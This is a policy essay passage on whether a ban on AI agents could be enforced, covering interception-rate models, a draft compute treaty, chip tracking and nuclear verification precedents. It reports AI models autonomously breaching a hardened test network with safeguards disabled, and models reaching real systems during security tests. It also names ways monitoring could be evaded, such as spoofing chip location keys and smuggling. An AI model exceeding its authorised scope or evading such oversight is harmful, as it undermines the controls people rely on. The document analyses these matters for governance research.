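Suppose that *N* builders are able to violate the ban, that each attempts it with probability *p* in a given year, and that the authorities stop a share *r* of the attempts before they succeed. On average there will be *Np* attempts a year, and *Np*(1 − *r*) of them will succeed. If society can tolerate at most ε successes a year, the interception rate has to satisfy

r ≥ 1 − ε/(Np)

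If *Np* is smaller than ε, the result is negative, which means the authorities don't need to stop anyone. The table uses ε = 0.01, or one success per century on average. It compares a population in which 1 percent of builders attempt a violation each year with one in which one in a million does.

| Builders | Attempts a year at *p* = 1% | Required interception rate | Attempts a year at *p* = one in a million | Required interception rate |
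|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.000005 | None |
| 5,000 | 50 | 99.98% | 0.005 | None |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 99.99998% | 5 | 99.8% |

With five builders and *p* = 1 percent, somebody attempts a violation about once in twenty years, and inspectors can miss one attempt in five. With 5 million builders, they can miss only one in 5 million, which means detecting 99.99998 percent of attempts. Compared with the 99.98 percent needed for 5,000 builders, the authorities would have to reduce their misses per attempt by a factor of a thousand, even though the two percentages look almost the same. Even highly functional states don't come close to this reliability for crimes they take very seriously. Bostrom mentions that rape and murder persist everywhere, although many governments try to prevent them.

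The required reliability also rises quickly. If the number of builders grows 4.2-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, the authorities must cut the share of attempts they miss by about three quarters every year just to keep the danger constant. Over eight years, they must cut it nearly 100,000-fold.

One success per century is not a very safe target when a success means devastation. If successes occur at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent in a decade and 50 percent in 69 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies a related model with two parameters to a world where thousands or millions of people could end civilization. It estimates the parameter for biotechnology from publication data in PubMed, an index of medical research. Even with optimistic assumptions about human behavior, the median survival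 time was decades to centuries, and after 80 times the median, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would remain. The median depends heavily on how many people would use such power, for which nobody has good data, but the model illustrates how a small yearly risk accumulates.

The formula treats the world as one jurisdiction, which makes the task look easier than it is. If a country with 1 percent of the attempts stops none of them, the worldwide interception rate cannot exceed 99 percent. Attempts may also come in bursts. A newly released open-weight model could prompt thousands within a week, and an agency staffed for an average week would miss more than usual.

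### Deterrence and prevention

Most law enforcement relies on deterrence. Police catch some offenders after the crime, courts punish them, and other people decide the crime isn't worth it. In the formula, deterrence lowers *p*, while prevention raises *r*. Governments in free societies have good reason to prefer deterrence, because detectives can investigate crimes that have already happened and leave everyone else alone.

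But deterrence works only on people who care what happens to them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable "apocalyptic residual", driven by hatred, revenge, delusion or even curiosity. This is his judgment, and he cites no survey or crime statistics for it. If he is right, 5 million builders would still make about five attempts a year even if harsh penalties deterred everyone else, and the authorities would still have to stop 99.8 percent of those attempts. The number of undeterrable builders grows with the total, so deterrence that was good enough for 5,000 builders can fail for 5 million.

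Punishment may also come too late. A court cannot deter the next violation if the first has devastated the country. An agent that has already copied itself to other computers might keep running after the police arrest its builder.

To prevent violations, the authorities must find people while they are still preparing. According to Bostrom, this is more feasible when the preparations take longer, are more visible, and can be distinguished from behavior that nobody wants to forbid. Building an agent from an open-weight model seems hard to detect in time, since it can be quick, needs no unusual equipment, and resembles ordinary programming. For the hardest cases, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that watches everyone all the time, and he acknowledges that it could serve a tyrant equally well.

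### Violations with good intentions

People who break the ban may have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a certain action alone. Each member makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value. If the action is harmful, the most optimistic member may still take it. The larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

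Let *V* be the true value of the action and *F*(*x*) the probability that a person's error is at most *x*. The probability that at least one of *N* people mistakenly acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* = −1, each person has a 16 percent chance of thinking the action beneficial, and with only four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent. If the action is much worse, with *V* = −3, each person has only about a 1 in 740 chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that somebody takes it is below 1 percent among five people, but 99.9 percent among 5,000.

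The paper gives the example of Australia, which had virtually no wild rabbits in the middle of the nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. A programmer who believes that a new agent is safe and could speed up medical research is in much the same position as Austin.

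Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations should act less readily than their own judgment suggests. In one version of their model, four people do best if each acts only when their estimate of the action's value exceeds 1, rather than 0. A legal ban imposes this kind of restraint on everyone. But someone who rejects the majority's opinion about agents may well reject the law that rests on it.

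The model assumes that people make errors independently. AI researchers read the same papers and often make the same mistakes, so the judgments of 5,000 researchers are not independent. Shared errors make the probability that someone builds an agent rise more slowly as the group grows, but they also mean that many people could mistakenly believe agents are safe and build them at the same time.

### Frequent violations and rare harm

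In Bostrom's easy nukes case, hardly anyone wants to do what is forbidden, and every violation is a disaster. By contrast, many people would want to break a ban on AI agents for ordinary reasons, and most of the agents they built might do little harm.

Bostrom's discussion of polluters suggests how high *p* could be. He imagines a private action that saves a person some fraction of their annual income and harms the world if half the population does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half of humanity. An agent that kept a shop's accounts, ordered its stock and answered its customers could save the owner a much larger share of their income. The table's value of 1 percent for *p* may therefore be too low for a ban with weak penalties.

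The harm can be included by letting *q* stand for the share of successful violations that turn out to be catastrophic. The condition becomes

r ≥ 1 − ε/(Npq)

If 1 percent of 5 million builders attempt a violation each year (*p*) and one in 10,000 successful violations is catastrophic (*q*), the required detection rate is 99.8 percent. The rate is the same if one builder in a million attempts a violation and every success is catastrophic, because both cases involve five attempts a year that would be catastrophic if they succeeded.

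But the work of the police is very different in the two cases. To stop 99.8 percent of violations when 50,000 people attempt one each year, the police must stop 49,900 people, nearly all of whom would have done no serious damage. They may be unable to tell which five attempts are the dangerous ones. The dangerous builders might also hide more carefully than the shopkeepers, and then the police could stop 99.8 percent of all violations and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

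But shopkeepers respond to fines, and to lawful AI services that are nearly as good. If these brought *p* down from 1 percent to one in 10,000, the required detection rate among people with ordinary motives would fall from 99.8 to 80 percent, the same as for five builders in the table. Conventional policing might achieve that, at least in countries with competent police. The five builders who can't be deterred would remain, however. If a malicious person with an illicit agent could cause a catastrophe, these five would push the overall requirement back up to nearly 99.8 percent, so much of the case for pervasive monitoring depends on whether such a person could.

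### What a single agent can do in 2026

The best evidence comes from hacking. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. AISI had not planted any weaknesses in the network.

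The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It had separate sections for offices, system administrators and researchers, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and software to block attacks on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Each model started on one computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research section. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

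*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, the best result on AISI's easier, weakly defended network was from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI recorded as completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

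The test left out much of what protects a real company. No security staff or defensive AI responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and skip breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, but this matters less for judging a ban on agents, because people who run open-weight models can often remove the safeguards too. The results may also understate what the models can do, since AISI expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve performance.

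GPT-6 Astra had more trouble with real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of whether the model could find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on only 14 to 17 percent in the first three categories.

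Individuals can't yet run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra independently. They will be able to around mid-2027 if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, as Barry's estimate suggests. Earlier in 2026, AISI found a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but warned that this does not show whether open models will match the big advances since then.

Unlike easy nukes, software is cheap to copy. A terrorist in Bostrom's story has to make and deliver each bomb, whereas a builder can start a second copy of an agent by paying for more computing. At $168 per attack, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attacks on networks like Zero Energy. That would be a very serious crime, but it would fall far short of what Bostrom defines as devastation. To cause that, an attack would have to disable power, food or medical supplies across many countries and prevent their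 recovery for a long time. A test on one office network cannot show whether an agent could do this.

Agents have also entered systems that nobody meant them to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. A well-meaning builder could have the same kind of accident, probably with less supervision than a large AI company provides.

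Criminals already use hacking agents, but the harm so far is limited. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission. But the article also reports that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agents were noisy and easy to detect, and standard security measures could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. This is closer to an increase in burglary than to easy nukes, which suggests that *q* is very small for the agents now in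 circulation.

### How many people want a catastrophe

People who cannot be deterred may be too few to matter. Most terrorists have political aims that destroying civilization would not serve, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and a cult devoted to ending the world will struggle to recruit competent members. The means to cause great harm have existed for decades, but no catastrophe on this scale has happened.

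With 5 million builders and ε = 0.01 in the formula, the authorities can ignore the problem only if fewer than one builder in 500 million would attempt a catastrophe in a given year. At that rate, the whole world would contain about 16 such people. Bostrom points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. It is therefore hard to believe that the true rate is low enough. It could easily be far below one in a million, though, which would lower the required interception rate.

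Catastrophes have not happened so far, possibly because mass destruction is harder than it looks, the people who want it are incompetent, or existing police and intelligence work is better than its critics assume. Only the last explanation would be very reassuring once capable agents are cheap, because an agent could make a hard task easier and supply the competence that earlier plotters lacked.

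### Whether ability and motive coincide

A related objection is that few of the people who would cause a catastrophe are able to. This is probably true while building an agent takes rare skills. Specialists have spent years in training, they have careers to lose, and their colleagues might notice if something were wrong. Employers can also screen them, as Bostrom recommends for biology laboratories during the first years of a dangerous technology, when few people can use it.

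However, falling costs weaken this protection. As more people become able to build agents, builders come to resemble the general population, so *p* rises along with *N*. Suppose one in 100 million specialists would attempt a catastrophe each year, compared with one in a million ordinary people. Going from 5,000 specialist builders to 5 million ordinary ones would then multiply the number of builders by 1,000, but the expected number of attempts by 100,000.

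It is not yet clear how much an agent can substitute for skill. In the Zero Energy test the models received only a goal and worked out the rest, which suggests that the person giving the goal would not need to know much about hacking. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and the NCSC's account of recent attacks describes faster and cheaper versions of what criminals could already do. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and a place to work, which an agent can't provide, and each of these gives the authorities another chance to notice.

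### Whether defenses can keep up

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a contrasting "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or governance. The two hypotheses are not strict opposites, because a technology that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation without refuting Nielsen's hypothesis.

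Nielsen came to think that the existence of cheap and ruinous technologies depends on contingent facts about the world, and not only on the laws of physics and the tools available, as he had once assumed. Whether a virus causes a pandemic, for example, depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. A hacking agent is likewise more dangerous when the software it attacks is weaker. Bostrom similarly allows that a period of vulnerability can end if protection becomes good enough and cheap enough.

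Defenders are already using AI to find flaws. In November, the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, though officials expected attacks to increase.

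Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks that AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which suits an automated system, and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked, and has to apply it to live systems, where a bad update can cause as much disruption as an attack. Companies therefore want a person to approve each change, which causes the same delay that gives trading firms a reason to replace supervised services with agents. Repairs can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

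Unlike policing, better defenses reduce *q* for every builder at once, including those unknown to the authorities. If *q* fell as fast as *N* grew, the required interception rate would stay the same. With the number of builders growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, defenders would have to cut *q* by about three quarters each year, for hospitals and small towns as well as for banks.

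## A few builders: treaties, inspections and audits

While only a few states and laboratories can build a general agent, the governments involved need an agreement and a way to check each other's compliance, which arms control specialists call verification. The checks don't have to be perfect, since in the earlier example with five builders, inspectors could miss one attempt in five.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty of this kind, with a commentary on each article. They work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Superintelligence is a different target from general agents, but the parties to either ban would have to find out what rival governments are doing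 on their computers.

### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft regulates training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

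A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. The limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the maximum for a new model. The treaty would limit operations because inspectors can count them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council on which each has a veto. Below the council, a technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

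The training limits would not stop anyone from connecting a permitted model to tools and running it as an agent. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and its definition of regulated training methods excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters. It therefore limits how capable agents can become, but a ban on agents would need further rules about use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the models then available did not seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. But they warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures. The hacking results of December 2026 suggest that this point is nearer than when they wrote.

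### Declarations, sales records and satellites

Verification begins with a declaration. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, giving its location, the type and number of chips, and how they are connected. States would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction. Only honest owners will declare their clusters, but the register makes later steps easier because any large cluster that inspectors find missing from it is a violation, whatever the chips were being used for.

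The next step is to compare the register with sales records. This is practical because few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC's factories need. Even a secret government project has probably bought chips through a traceable seller. Sales records are less useful once chips have changed hands informally, and inspectors may learn little from them about a country that makes its own chips, as China is beginning to do.

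Satellites can find large undeclared data centers. A site with more than 10,000 H100s has a big building, an electrical substation and a lot of waste heat. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had turned one into a data center. Smaller sites are much harder to see. The table gives their judgment of the smallest cluster each method could help foreign inspectors find.

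| Method | Very useful down to | Somewhat useful down to |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' reports | 16 chips | 16 chips |
| Sales records | 16 chips | 16 chips |
| Whistleblowers | 16 chips | 16 chips |
| Site inspections | 100 chips | 16 chips |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
| Electricity data | 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
| Interviews with staff | Never | 16 chips |
| Chips that report their location | Never | 16 chips |

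These are estimates, since nobody has tried such a search. They imply that inspectors can use physical evidence to find clusters of more than around 1,000 chips, but depend on paperwork and informants to find smaller ones. The proposed schedule reflects this. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day, but would need two years to find the smallest ones covered by the treaty.

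### Inspecting sites and watching chips

When there is evidence of a hidden site, a party can ask for a challenge inspection. The host country must give access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and in the meantime other parties may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The weak point is that the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. It starts with only two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but the procedure works best against other countries, which matter less to the treaty.

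After inspectors find the chips, they still have to learn what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for this. A data center logs everything its chips do. Inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work in a facility that both sides trust and compare the results. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

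That is a demanding standard for a large site. According to the draft treaty's figures, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, which is 0.3 percent of a year, so the operator would have to account for about 99.7 percent of the chips' time that year.

Inspectors might instead make training impractical. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a model answering questions in text needs to send very little. Operators could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run existing models, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing technology. The method would not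 stop a data center from running agents, since an agent's instructions and actions are mostly text too.

Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each chip, which would record the chip's work and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Engineers could perhaps design and test one version in under two years. But most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of research, and on-site inspectors would have to make up for their absence. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

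### Informants and the response to violations

Cameras and satellites could not monitor some projects, such as those on military bases, but these projects would still need engineers, technicians and suppliers. The draft would cancel any contract that forbids these people to report a violation, and offer asylum to them and their families. It does not pay them, because governments might see payment as bribing their citizens to defect. Informants are more likely to expose a project with hundreds of staff than one with five, so this method also becomes less useful as projects get smaller.

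A state accused by another party has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain. The council can then demand more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft allows other parties to sabotage or bomb the data center as a last resort.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to prevent anything. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes less than three hours and would finish before the accused state had to answer its first letter. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times as large would take the same chips about twelve days, long enough for inspectors to interrupt it if they already knew where the chips were. The treaty therefore depends much more on keeping track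 of chips in advance than on investigating suspicious events.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and the results so far are poor. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, despite American export controls. That wide range reflects how little outsiders know. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten data centers of 10,000 chips each, or 6,250 clusters of 16, none of which would have to be on the treaty's register.

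*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a company in Singapore might buy chips under a valid license and quietly send them on to China. It proposes that sellers obtain a license identifying each chip and its buyer, and that owners report every resale or move. More officials would visit data centers to check the chips against the records, and sealed cameras would monitor the chips between visits.

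Chips could also help authorities track them. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers from how long signals take to reach it from several known places. New firmware, the software built into a chip, could shut the chip down if it was in the wrong country or if the authorities didn't regularly renew its permission to run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling without ending it. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that someone who extracts a chip's secret cryptographic key can make it report a false location. The owner of an older chip can also choose not to install the new firmware. For these reasons, the draft treaty begins with physical searches. According to its commentary, chips secure enough to monitor from a distance are an estimated two to five years of development away.

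A treaty would have one advantage over export controls, because China would have a reason to find smuggled chips if it wanted the treaty to work. It has little reason to help the United States enforce rules aimed at China. But if China secretly wanted to cheat on the treaty, the smuggled chips would be the obvious ones to use first, since they appear in no official record.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

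*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system that states widely adopted has no known major failure. For example, a network of 300 sensors built for the test ban detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

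Earlier systems did much worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, originally checked only the material that governments declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to those that inspectors visited, and came close to building a bomb before the 1991 war exposed the program. The IAEA also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to report hidden plants, doubted that most countries could build them, and believed that no government would accept searches of undeclared sites.

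After Iraq, many states signed an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit a wide range of nuclear sites at 24 hours' notice and, with some conditions, take samples almost anywhere. This system has no failures on record, but it has barely been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while under it, and inspectors found traces of undeclared work there without learning the details. Inspections are also slow. In 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol.

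Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2023, only North Korea had obtained them, after withdrawing from the treaty. Six of the seven attempts therefore failed, an interception rate of 86 percent, which is slightly above the 80 percent that five builders would require. But inspectors were only partly responsible for these failures. A war stopped Iraq's program, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been one. A nuclear program also takes years and can fail at many points, which gives other countries time to act. The same inspectors would probably stop a smaller share of attempts to train a model.

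Baker concludes that states could manage the foreseeable difficulties of an AI treaty as they managed those of nuclear arms control, if they prepare. Engineers need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are working on. Governments also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they can extend quickly. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of their more important long-range missiles.

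Baker's optimism covers only the training of models on industrial numbers of specialized chips, and it assumes that ordinary chips do not provide a way around the rules. He suggests that the authorities could respect privacy by inspecting only data centers, not households. These conditions hold while there are few builders, but falling costs remove them.

### Telling agents from services without exposing secrets

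Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's forbidden uses from its permitted ones and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognize and has no civilian purpose. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks closely enough to find out may also learn valuable trade secrets. This is one reason the treaty against biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system.

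Daley places large AI data centers between the two. They are as visible as silos, but the same building may serve a commercial product, a research team and an intelligence agency. An inspector who measured how its owners use it could learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

A ban on agents alone would be closer to the fermenter case, since chips and electricity bills don't show whether a company is training a service or an agent. To tell which, inspectors would have to examine the training data and the tasks on which the developer rewards the model, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. A limit on all large training runs avoids most of this intrusion, because inspectors only need to know how much computing took place, but it also forbids the large services that supporters of a ban on agents want to keep. The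 draft treaty mostly takes this broader approach, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, though it still makes developers submit all their code and data for medium-sized runs.

Better monitoring technology may not resolve this conflict, and it can make agreement harder. Better analysis helps inspectors catch violations, but it also lets them use harmless-looking records to infer more, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rivals less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in those countries use the uncertainty to demand more access, which worsens the fear of spying.

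How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways for inspectors to check compliance without learning secrets. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on Russian and American missiles through soft covers that hid their design. Daley wants an equivalent for AI, in which the inspected country can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of secret information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a determined state.

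### Small clusters and individual researchers

According to the argument, enforcement shifts to individuals only after the number of builders has grown. But the draft treaty covers some individuals from the start, even though only two governments have to join it.

Scher and colleagues propose requiring registration for any cluster with more than 16 chips or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, but startups and university departments do. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes, so anyone who wanted to run it on their own AI chips would need a registered cluster. To find small owners who don't register, Scher and colleagues suggest that police pose as buyers and sellers of chips and monitor repair shops and the black market, which are methods more typical of drug enforcement than of arms control.

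The draft's limits on research affect people more directly. They cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the technical body prohibits. They would also keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields. Verification could include tracking where these researchers work, having American and Chinese officials interview them, and placing auditors inside some organizations.

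Scher and colleagues assume that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can train, the authorities would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, the limit would fall below one chip in less than two years. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be morally undesirable in any case. They would restrict research to avoid this situation.

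This is a serious answer to the argument because it challenges the premise that costs keep falling. If it worked, governments would have to watch thousands of specialists rather than millions of amateurs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments have tracked nuclear scientists in similar ways, and after the Cold War an international center gave Soviet weapons experts peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge.

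But the relevant group could be much larger. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Even according to the draft's commentary, a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will reveal less of it. Stopping progress completely therefore seems unlikely, but slowing it would still help. If the yearly gain fell from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the limit would shrink from 16 chips to one in almost seven years instead of about two and a half.

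### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep a promise to stop. Armed forces want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think rival states will instead restrain each other through threats. If one country tries to gain a decisive lead in AI, the others will sabotage its project, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

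The threats rise in steps. A state might begin by spying on a laboratory's messages, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the largest projects hard to protect, since an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to insiders. They recommend that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, and build data centers far from cities.

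The main advantage of this arrangement over inspections is that it doesn't need a treaty or the consent of the country being watched. But it is not a ban on agents, because a government with reason to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance still has little reason to risk a war over an office assistant. States would also still need verification, because an intelligence agency that mistakes an ordinary data center for a forbidden project could start a conflict by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will persuade states to allow inspections. The draft treaty contains much the same threat, but places it after inspections, complaints and sanctions.

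Sabotage also works only against a small number of large targets. Nobody can bomb every office that might contain 16 chips, and destroying the computers that trained a model does not destroy copies stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that terrorists and other private groups are harder to deter, and propose limiting what these groups can obtain. Besides tracking chips, they want laboratories to protect their model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, and companies to block dangerous requests. They also want an international rule against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. These proposals resemble the draft treaty's controls on chips, but they would leave the large laboratories free to build agents.

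### Commitments made by December 2026

No government has agreed to anything like the draft treaty. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

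The accord at first had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that each company would set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

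The companies will choose and hire these auditors, who will check the safety of models the companies are free to build. The accord also doesn't cover Chinese laboratories, so it could not reassure either government about the other. It could still be useful as the kind of limited system Baker recommends, if the auditors gain experience inside the laboratories and a later law gives them more power.

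Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even a stricter agreement couldn't be used to verify a ban on agents without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

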